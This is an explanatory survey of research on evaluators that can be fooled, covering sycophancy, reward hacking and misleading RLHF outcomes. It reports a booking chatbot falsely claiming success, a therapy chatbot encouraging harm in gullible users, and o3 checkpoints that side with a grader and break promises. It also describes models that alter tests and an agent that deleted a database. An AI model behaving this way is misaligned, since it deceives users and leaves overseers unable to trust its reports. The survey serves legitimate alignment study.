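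Roger and colleagues' simplest dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that starts out containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks, for example by leaving a hard rock in its place and overwriting the functions that report shine and description. They call this a fake positive. The evaluator trains on a trusted set where the measurements are always right and a larger untrusted set where they are sometimes wrong, without labels showing where they are wrong. It then has to rank programs that really kept the diamond above fake positives.

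The other datasets contain stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits, texts altered according to hidden conditions, and programs that pass every test case but may still be wrong.

One technique looks for tampering that only partly worked. If two measurements show a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, then used it to look for similar signs when all the measurements agreed. On the diamond programs, this and three other techniques beat simple baselines. On the stories, it did best of all the techniques but fell well short of an almost perfect classifier trained on the true answers.

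The stories also provide some of the clearest support for the original worry. Probes trained on the trusted stories, which were easy cases with correct labels, sometimes did worse than chance on the cases that mattered, ranking fake positives above real ones.

On the programs with test cases, no technique came close to the classifier trained on true answers. The models could barely predict the test results, so this failure may reflect weak models more than a tendency to copy the measurements. The datasets are also artificial. The researchers wrote the tampering in the diamond programs by hand, and an agent trained to pass the checks might leave different traces or none.

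### Preference for agreement

Real reward models learn from people's choices, to which no researcher has deliberately added errors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied one likely error in these choices, which is preferring an answer because it agrees with the user. They call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with the user.

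"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those descriptions to predict which response people had chosen. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. People were more likely to choose a response that agreed with the user's views, and this was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

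The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed the same mixture. It tended to prefer truthful corrections to well-written responses that confirmed a user's mistake, but neither it nor people did so reliably. Sharma and colleagues then made a second evaluator from the same network by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. When they used each evaluator to pick the best of several responses, the second evaluator's picks were more truthful. The network therefore contained information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

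Later reward models vary widely in how often they adopt a user's wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where the user suggests an answer. Models that had originally preferred the right answer switched to the user's wrong one 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. In one series of models, the version with 8 billion parameters switched less often than the one with 0.6 billion on all four sets. On mathematics, the larger model switched 25% of the time and the smaller one 60%. Erasing the internal direction associated with agreement often lowered the rate, but it raised another model's rate on mathematics from 76% to 89%.

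These switches do not show that raters taught the models to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people's choices favored agreement. An automatic grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The figures below give the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

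| Claims by users | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on responses in their own conversations. When these users made an invalid moral claim, they clearly preferred responses that endorsed it. The paid raters behind HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, only played the part of the user and showed this preference much less.

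A reward model could learn sycophancy even from correct labels. If most claims users make are true, "prefer the response that agrees" predicts raters' choices well, and a model that learns this rule will also apply it to false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest rebalancing the data. Adding examples of users being wrong would help only if raters can tell that they are wrong.

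### Labels without raters

A more radical response is to leave raters out of the labelling. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained language model label a dataset itself and then finetune it on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label of one example | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

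The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The second part penalises sets of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time.

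A model trained this way was right 77.0% of the time when checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for the same model trained on correct labels. The figures were 90.9% and 92.0% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is evidence that the model did not learn the human simulator, because it was usually right on questions where popular belief and truth differ. However, the pretraining text probably also contains many corrections of these misconceptions.

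On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the method beat training on human labels. But each training label came from one person, while the correct answer in the test was the majority view of four people. The method could therefore have won by avoiding individual raters' mistakes, even if it repeated errors that most people share.

Wen and colleagues also compared the method with human supervision in a full training run. They built one reward model from 5,000 comparisons labelled by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and another from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. They then trained an assistant against each for 250,000 episodes. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human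 labels were particularly good. The scores came from a third reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison would miss any fault that this model failed to detect.

ICM can find only concepts already prominent in the pretrained model. In a test designed to make it fail, the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because they favour labels that are simple to describe given what the pretrained model has learned. The simplest labels may be the true ones, but they may instead reflect what most people would say, which is also predictable and mostly free of contradictions.

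Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this danger with datasets in which another feature was more prominent than truth. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Training on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the size of numbers, did not solve the problem.

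The study tested prompting and probes but not finetuning, so it did not cover all of Wen and colleagues' procedure. It included a method related to ICM that uses less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has the true answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### Evaluators that watch actions

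Answers to questions are short, but an evaluator of an agent's run has to follow a series of events. It also often learns from labels that are cruder than a rater's judgement.

Many evaluators for robots learn from recordings of successful demonstrations, in which frame t of T has the label t/T. These labels are roughly right because later frames in a successful run are usually closer to the goal. But suppose a robot puts a cup on a plate halfway through a run and then knocks it off. An evaluator that has learned to recognise how late a frame is will keep raising its score, while one that has learned the task should lower it. The usual test checks whether scores rise over a successful recording, so it cannot distinguish the two evaluators.

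In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. They labelled which of the task's conditions held at each moment. Sets of contrasting runs separated a motion from its effect, a right destination from a wrong one, and a lasting result from one that the robot later undid. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select good ones, but step-by-step scores tracked how far along the run seemed to be more closely than whether the robot had met the task's conditions. No evaluator gave any signal when the camera view left out the decisive fact. One evaluator that filtered finished runs well was the worst at detecting lost progress, so an evaluator can be good enough for choosing data but still be a poor guide for training a policy at every step.

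Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such evaluators with people's ratings of robot runs. Given two runs of the same task, the evaluators agreed with people about which was better in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52% to 62% for using tools. Chance agreement would be 50%. In one run, the robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three evaluators kept raising their scores.

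Here the people were right and the evaluators were wrong, so copied rater errors cannot explain the failure. But it shares a cause with the human simulator, because a convenient rule fitted the training labels as well as the intended rule did. Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to robotics datasets, which usually leave out failed runs. They argue that developers should collect and publish failures, including dangerous ones. When they added videos of real failures to one evaluator's prompt, its rankings agreed better with people's and it approved fewer bad runs. The proposal relies on somebody recognising the failures, so it is better suited to visible failures, such as a lid hitting a bowl, than to failures that fooled everyone who watched.

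Evaluators of computer-using agents show a bias closer to that of human raters. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models that read both text and screenshots on 1,019 runs. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The models tended to accept runs in which the agent had failed but declared success, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. On 284 hard runs, the best model was right less than 70% of the time, and the models averaged 52%.

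The human raters had also disagreed on most of those hard runs. This overlap could arise because the models learned from people's judgements, but it could also arise because the runs are hard for both people and models. Training can reduce the leniency. Sun and colleagues trained two smaller judges specifically to reject false successes, and the improvement carried over to other benchmarks.

### Why a person's errors may be harder to escape

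In most of the experiments that give evidence against the human simulator, the errors came from a small model or a rule. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make avoiding raters' errors look too easy. Their student models had never learned to predict small models, whereas language models get a lot of practice at predicting people by training on human writing. Human raters' mistakes may therefore be more like the reproducible errors in the experiment on science questions than the random ones. The encouraging trend with size could even reverse with human raters, since a larger model may be worse at imitating a small model but better at imitating a person.

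The truth may also have been unusually easy to find in these tests, because pretraining text contains answers to many benchmark questions. It does not record whether an agent's new piece of software works. Burns and colleagues tested this concern using image models pretrained without category labels. Their supervisor classified 56.6% of images correctly, and two students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. A model trained on flawed labels can therefore still learn to give correct answers that were not in its pretraining data, at least for recognising everyday objects.

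Artificial errors can be easier to copy than real ones. When Burns and colleagues mislabeled the longest questions, students learned that simple pattern faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. The errors of a rater who trusts any run that ends with a confident summary might be just as easy to copy.

Few of the experiments combine people's actual mistakes with an independent record of the truth. Wen and colleagues came close with a task that people do poorly, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time, and a model labelling the data for itself reached 80%. Prompting the model with 48 human labels, of which only 54% were right, did not bring out that ability. But labels so close to chance contain little information, so the result does not show whether the model copied people's errors or learned nothing from them. Burns and colleagues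 suggest a cleaner test, in which children of about eight or nine label examples for the strongest available model and researchers compare what it learns with the correct answers.

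## Training experiments: looking good or doing well

A policy can exploit an evaluator that repeats raters' mistakes, but it may never learn to do so during training. To find out, researchers train a policy and compare how good its work looks with how good it is.

### Work that convinces more raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge language models' work before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. (Jiaxin Wen also led the later work on models that label their own data.)

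QuALITY consists of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. APPS consists of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

For QuALITY, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments in this same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate a rater. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters'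 verdicts and 0.49 between the true results and raters' verdicts.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with the full passage and three minutes for each. Reading a whole passage takes about 15 minutes, so they could at best search it for the relevant part. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option of running their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

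| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The paper's abstract reports that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% on both tasks.

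Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that builds on these results, puts the change with the Chatbot Arena reward at −1.8 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so approval minus correctness rose by 11.2. That difference equals wrong answers accepted minus right answers rejected. The two kinds of error together rose by 7.4 points, so wrong answers accepted must have risen by 9.3 points and right answers rejected must have fallen by 1.9. Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation relative to the initial model.

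The direction of these increases is more certain than their size. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on questions that both the initial and the trained model got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students and for more than 70% of the freelancers. Raters spent as long on the trained models' work as on the initial models', or slightly longer, so less effort does not explain the rise.

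The raters' written reasons help explain what misled them. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the initial model supported the wrong answer with a vague argument. The trained model supported the same answer with invented quotations full of figures, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Both models made up evidence, but raters often saw that the initial model's was irrelevant. The initial model's arguments also contradicted themselves more, for instance by starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other.

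Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas those from the initial model typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic and fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the initial model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear structure let the rater spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed 32.6%. The rater struggled to follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed all three.

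As a control, the team trained models on the true results. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on this model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, gives this result as the explanation to use if its own probe finds nothing.

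### What the models could see

Wen and colleagues said their results came from a standard RLHF pipeline that did nothing to steer the models towards misleading people. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* While rerunning the code to build on it, they had noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

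The code contains a likely reason. The reward models for QuALITY received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. The policy received only the start of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. A policy without that information can rarely find the right answer, but it can still learn to write plausible arguments.

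The original paper does not mention the shortening. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so readers could not have worked out which model received it.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not process texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and gave the reward model new prompts that showed which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy and reward now rose together. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again.

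| Run | Policy sees | Reward model sees the passage | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Start of the passage | No | About 52% to about 50% |
| New model and prompts | Start of the passage | No | Stays near chance (50%) |
| New model, new prompts and full texts | Whole passage | Yes | 49% to 72% |

Full texts clearly made a large difference to accuracy, but it is less clear what removed the reward hacking, which the critics define as rising reward with falling accuracy. In their summary, they attribute it entirely to the missing text. But the reward hacking had already disappeared in the run that still withheld the text, so the newer model or the new prompts may have been enough to remove it. Their definition is also narrow. It excludes a policy whose arguments score ever higher while its accuracy stays at chance, although raters would be no safer from such a policy.

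The critics did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the training on APPS. One run with full texts took eight high-end processors about three days, and the critics had a small academic budget. Without new human judgements, nobody knows whether the errors that remained at 72% accuracy were harder to spot. Even if they were, training could still leave people better off. For example, if raters accepted 70% of wrong answers instead of 47%, they would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases, down from 24% before training, because fewer answers would be wrong.

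On APPS the flaws are milder. The code truncated 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have favoured dense programs that are harder to read. The critics think these flaws could explain part of the effect but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

The original team's reply appeared with the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward to represent weak supervision, but had never prompted, finetuned or rewarded the models to deceive people. In their account, a reward model that is not given the article represents a rater who has too little time to check a long one. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

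The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can still look up a key sentence, which a reward model without the passage cannot do, and the freelancers judged the initial model's answers correctly 57% to 59% of the time, a little better than guessing. A shortage of raters' time also doesn't explain why the policy saw so little of the passage, since a model can read all of it however busy people are.

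Real people did accept more wrong work after training, and the flaws in the code only affect the explanation for that result. The experiment is good evidence that training against a score with little connection to the truth can produce work that fools both people and the reward model, but poor evidence about how often RLHF does this when the policy can do the task and the reward model can check it. The programming result is more reliable because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended partly on whether the program worked, though that reward came from a rule rather than human ratings.

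Neither team tried the combination most relevant to agents, in which the policy sees everything and the reward model does not. For example, an agent that hides an error message has information that its rater lacks.

### Training on users' approval

A booking assistant in an earlier experiment was in this position. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, similar to the thumbs up or down people give in a chat window. Micah Carroll later co-wrote the critique. The assistant tried to book a ticket with a software tool, which returned an error. The user could read the conversation but not the tool's output.

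Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The false claim works only because users rate the conversation before they discover that they have no ticket. Hindsight feedback is meant to prevent this by asking for the rating after the consequences are known.

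In each round of training, a language model played the users, and the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones. The chatbot started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. It could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, so a policy can find what its raters overrate without an elaborate search.

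Every user of the booking assistant lacks the same information, but people differ in other weaknesses. Williams and colleagues also tested a therapy chatbot, with users who talked about temptations such as drug use or theft. They made some users "gameable", meaning these users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Background notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also tell the groups apart when the notes did not mention gullibility.

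Such behaviour is easy to miss. A developer who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users and the model it started from.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful replies. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the tests overstated how much safer the chatbot had become. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success, which the filter caught, and learned instead to discourage users from booking, which the filter, as a second evaluator, tended to miss.

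Reading the therapy chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes alongside an explicit plan to manipulate them.

The simulated users are the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers instructed a language model to reward bad replies in certain situations, so they assumed that users have this flaw and tested only whether training would exploit it. They argue that a small minority of real users plausibly behave this way, but did not measure how many do. Conversations lasted one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm further.

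Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users in one respect, because a policy usually has no information about who will rate its work and can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. This protection disappears when raters talk to the policy themselves and reveal what they are like. It also doesn't help with missing information, which affects all raters.

A related case occurred with real users in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was too eager to please them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out theoretical conditions under which a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then changes the policy's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the answers to tests into their code or playing down problems. It interprets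 this as a sign that models increasingly aim at good scores in general.

### Whether a model follows its grader

A policy can learn to hide errors without representing a rater at all, but one that works out what its grader rewards could also invent tricks for situations that never came up in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this kind of policy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

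Ordinary testing cannot measure this. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers act identically. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader has some other preference is unreliable too, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
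2. They finetuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions.

Suppose the first copy uses them in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%. The 60-point gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The gap would be negative if the model sided with users and zero if it ignored both.

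The documents describe users' preferences as well as the grader's because the team found a flaw in a simpler design. A model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and follow the grader's preference in order to serve them. If the two preferences conflict, a wish to serve users can no longer explain why the model follows the grader.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed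 the documents better, all the gaps should have widened. The gap in favour of the grader grew unevenly, though, and the evidence for its growth was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

Choosing between loops and list comprehensions is not a moral decision, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each copy broke its promise.

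| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of these documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model already acted as if the grader rewarded finishing. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

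To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained two models that cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The method also correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It did less well with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had been less effective.

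All the evidence about change during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The finetuning may have altered more than the beliefs it targeted. The method also took many adjustments before it gave reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean only that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

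The grader in the documents was a program that scores code. If the grader is instead a person who can be fooled, siding with the grader means aiming for whatever that person would approve. The policy then resembles the human simulator from the SmartVault thought experiment, except that it acts on its prediction of the rater's verdict instead of reporting it. As with the vault's search for plans, nothing leads it to favor real success over apparent success when the rater could not tell them apart.

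Better labels might not fix a reward-seeking policy. Suppose developers discover that their agent hides error messages, and they have raters mark it down for this. A policy that had merely picked up the habit would lose it, but a reward-seeking one might learn only that raters now read the error log, and keep hiding failures where it expects nobody to look. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern in general terms, warning that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its aims.

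The same sensitivity could also help developers, since the late checkpoint nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty. An agent that expected a thorough inspection would have a reason to report its failures, but raters who regularly accept failed work would reward it for dropping that expectation. Højmark and colleagues tested only the automatic grader. A direct test would use documents in which human raters read only an agent's final summary, while developers want the task done.

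## What deployed systems show

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward bad replies. A ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 is some evidence that real users do.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail about the training.

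OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

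We can illustrate how that could happen with invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, while users' votes score the flattering reply two points above the correction. If votes make up 20% of the total reward, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training then favours flattery, although neither signal's scores have changed.

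Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the votes contributed. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new signal.

Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their votes, preferences and usage were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The company launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

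The user trial best illustrates raters approving what they should not. Users' approval helped train the model and then served as evidence that the training had worked. Such a trial cannot reveal that a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way, because the users in the trial have the same weakness as the users whose votes trained it. The expert testers, who spent much longer with the model and judged it against written principles, did notice something.

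The case concerns chat replies, not multi-step action. Users could read the replies they voted on in full, and no error message was hidden from them, but they could not see how the advice would turn out. Some may also have voted for replies because they enjoyed the flattery, which is different from mistaking failed work for a success. The update is therefore evidence that training can amplify what people approve of too readily, but not that it teaches agents to conceal failures.

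OpenAI monitored the release for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, and started the full rollback the next day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight. The first account also describes a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback, which resembles the hindsight feedback described earlier. Both accounts appeared too soon to report whether these measures worked.

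### How much checking people do

The most detailed figures on human checking of agents come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and on survey answers from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in regular or pilot use. In 74% of cases people checked the agent's output, while 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. About 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

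The paper's summary describes the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure is the share who used human checking at all. Only 31 people answered the question, so the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates because the field is changing quickly.

The interviews help explain why people do so much of the evaluation. Compilers and software tests give coding agents quick feedback, but an agent that prepares insurance approvals may get none until a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. Every team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. Experts typically reviewed the cases where the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of its high-confidence cases, which could include mistakes they would otherwise not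 see.

Most of these reviewers do not supply ratings for RLHF. Only one of the 20 teams used a model trained by reinforcement learning, and most used unmodified commercial models. A reviewer who wrongly approves an answer lets that answer through, but usually does not train the agent to produce more like it. That changes if the model's developer collects the approvals as feedback, as OpenAI did with its buttons.

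*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a later interview study, also found that developers rely heavily on human judgement but hope to automate it. Their main sources were their own intuition, users' feedback and experts' assessments. Meanwhile, agents' tasks are getting longer. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. Stopping such a run every ten steps for a person to review it would lose much of the time the agent saves.

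### Errors noticed too late

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one kind, nobody notices an error before it affects other people or the agent's later actions. For example, an agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. In another kind, the failure is visible but happens too fast to stop. A coding agent in the program Cursor deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

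A rater could easily mark down the deleted database. The login check is more worrying for training because a rater who opened one of those apps and logged in successfully might well have approved it. The flaw in the check resembles the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted in their programming experiment.

The incidents cannot show how common either kind of failure is, because a repository can record a failure only after someone notices and publicises it. Repositories also miss some publicised cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one repository and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the two had collected their cases independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents, of which they had recorded 30. Such estimates cannot count failures that nobody detected, because neither repository could have recorded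 them. A report of a deleted database also does not show whether raters' mistakes during training made the deletion more likely.

Complete records of runs are more informative. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had the language model Claude read 95 failed benchmark runs from start to finish. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes such evidence much easier to find.

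A simple text search of the same collection found that in 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A rater who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect this.

### When the agent writes the report

Agents that do research also write up their results, so anyone judging the research usually starts from the agent's own account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which those accounts were misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and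 Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

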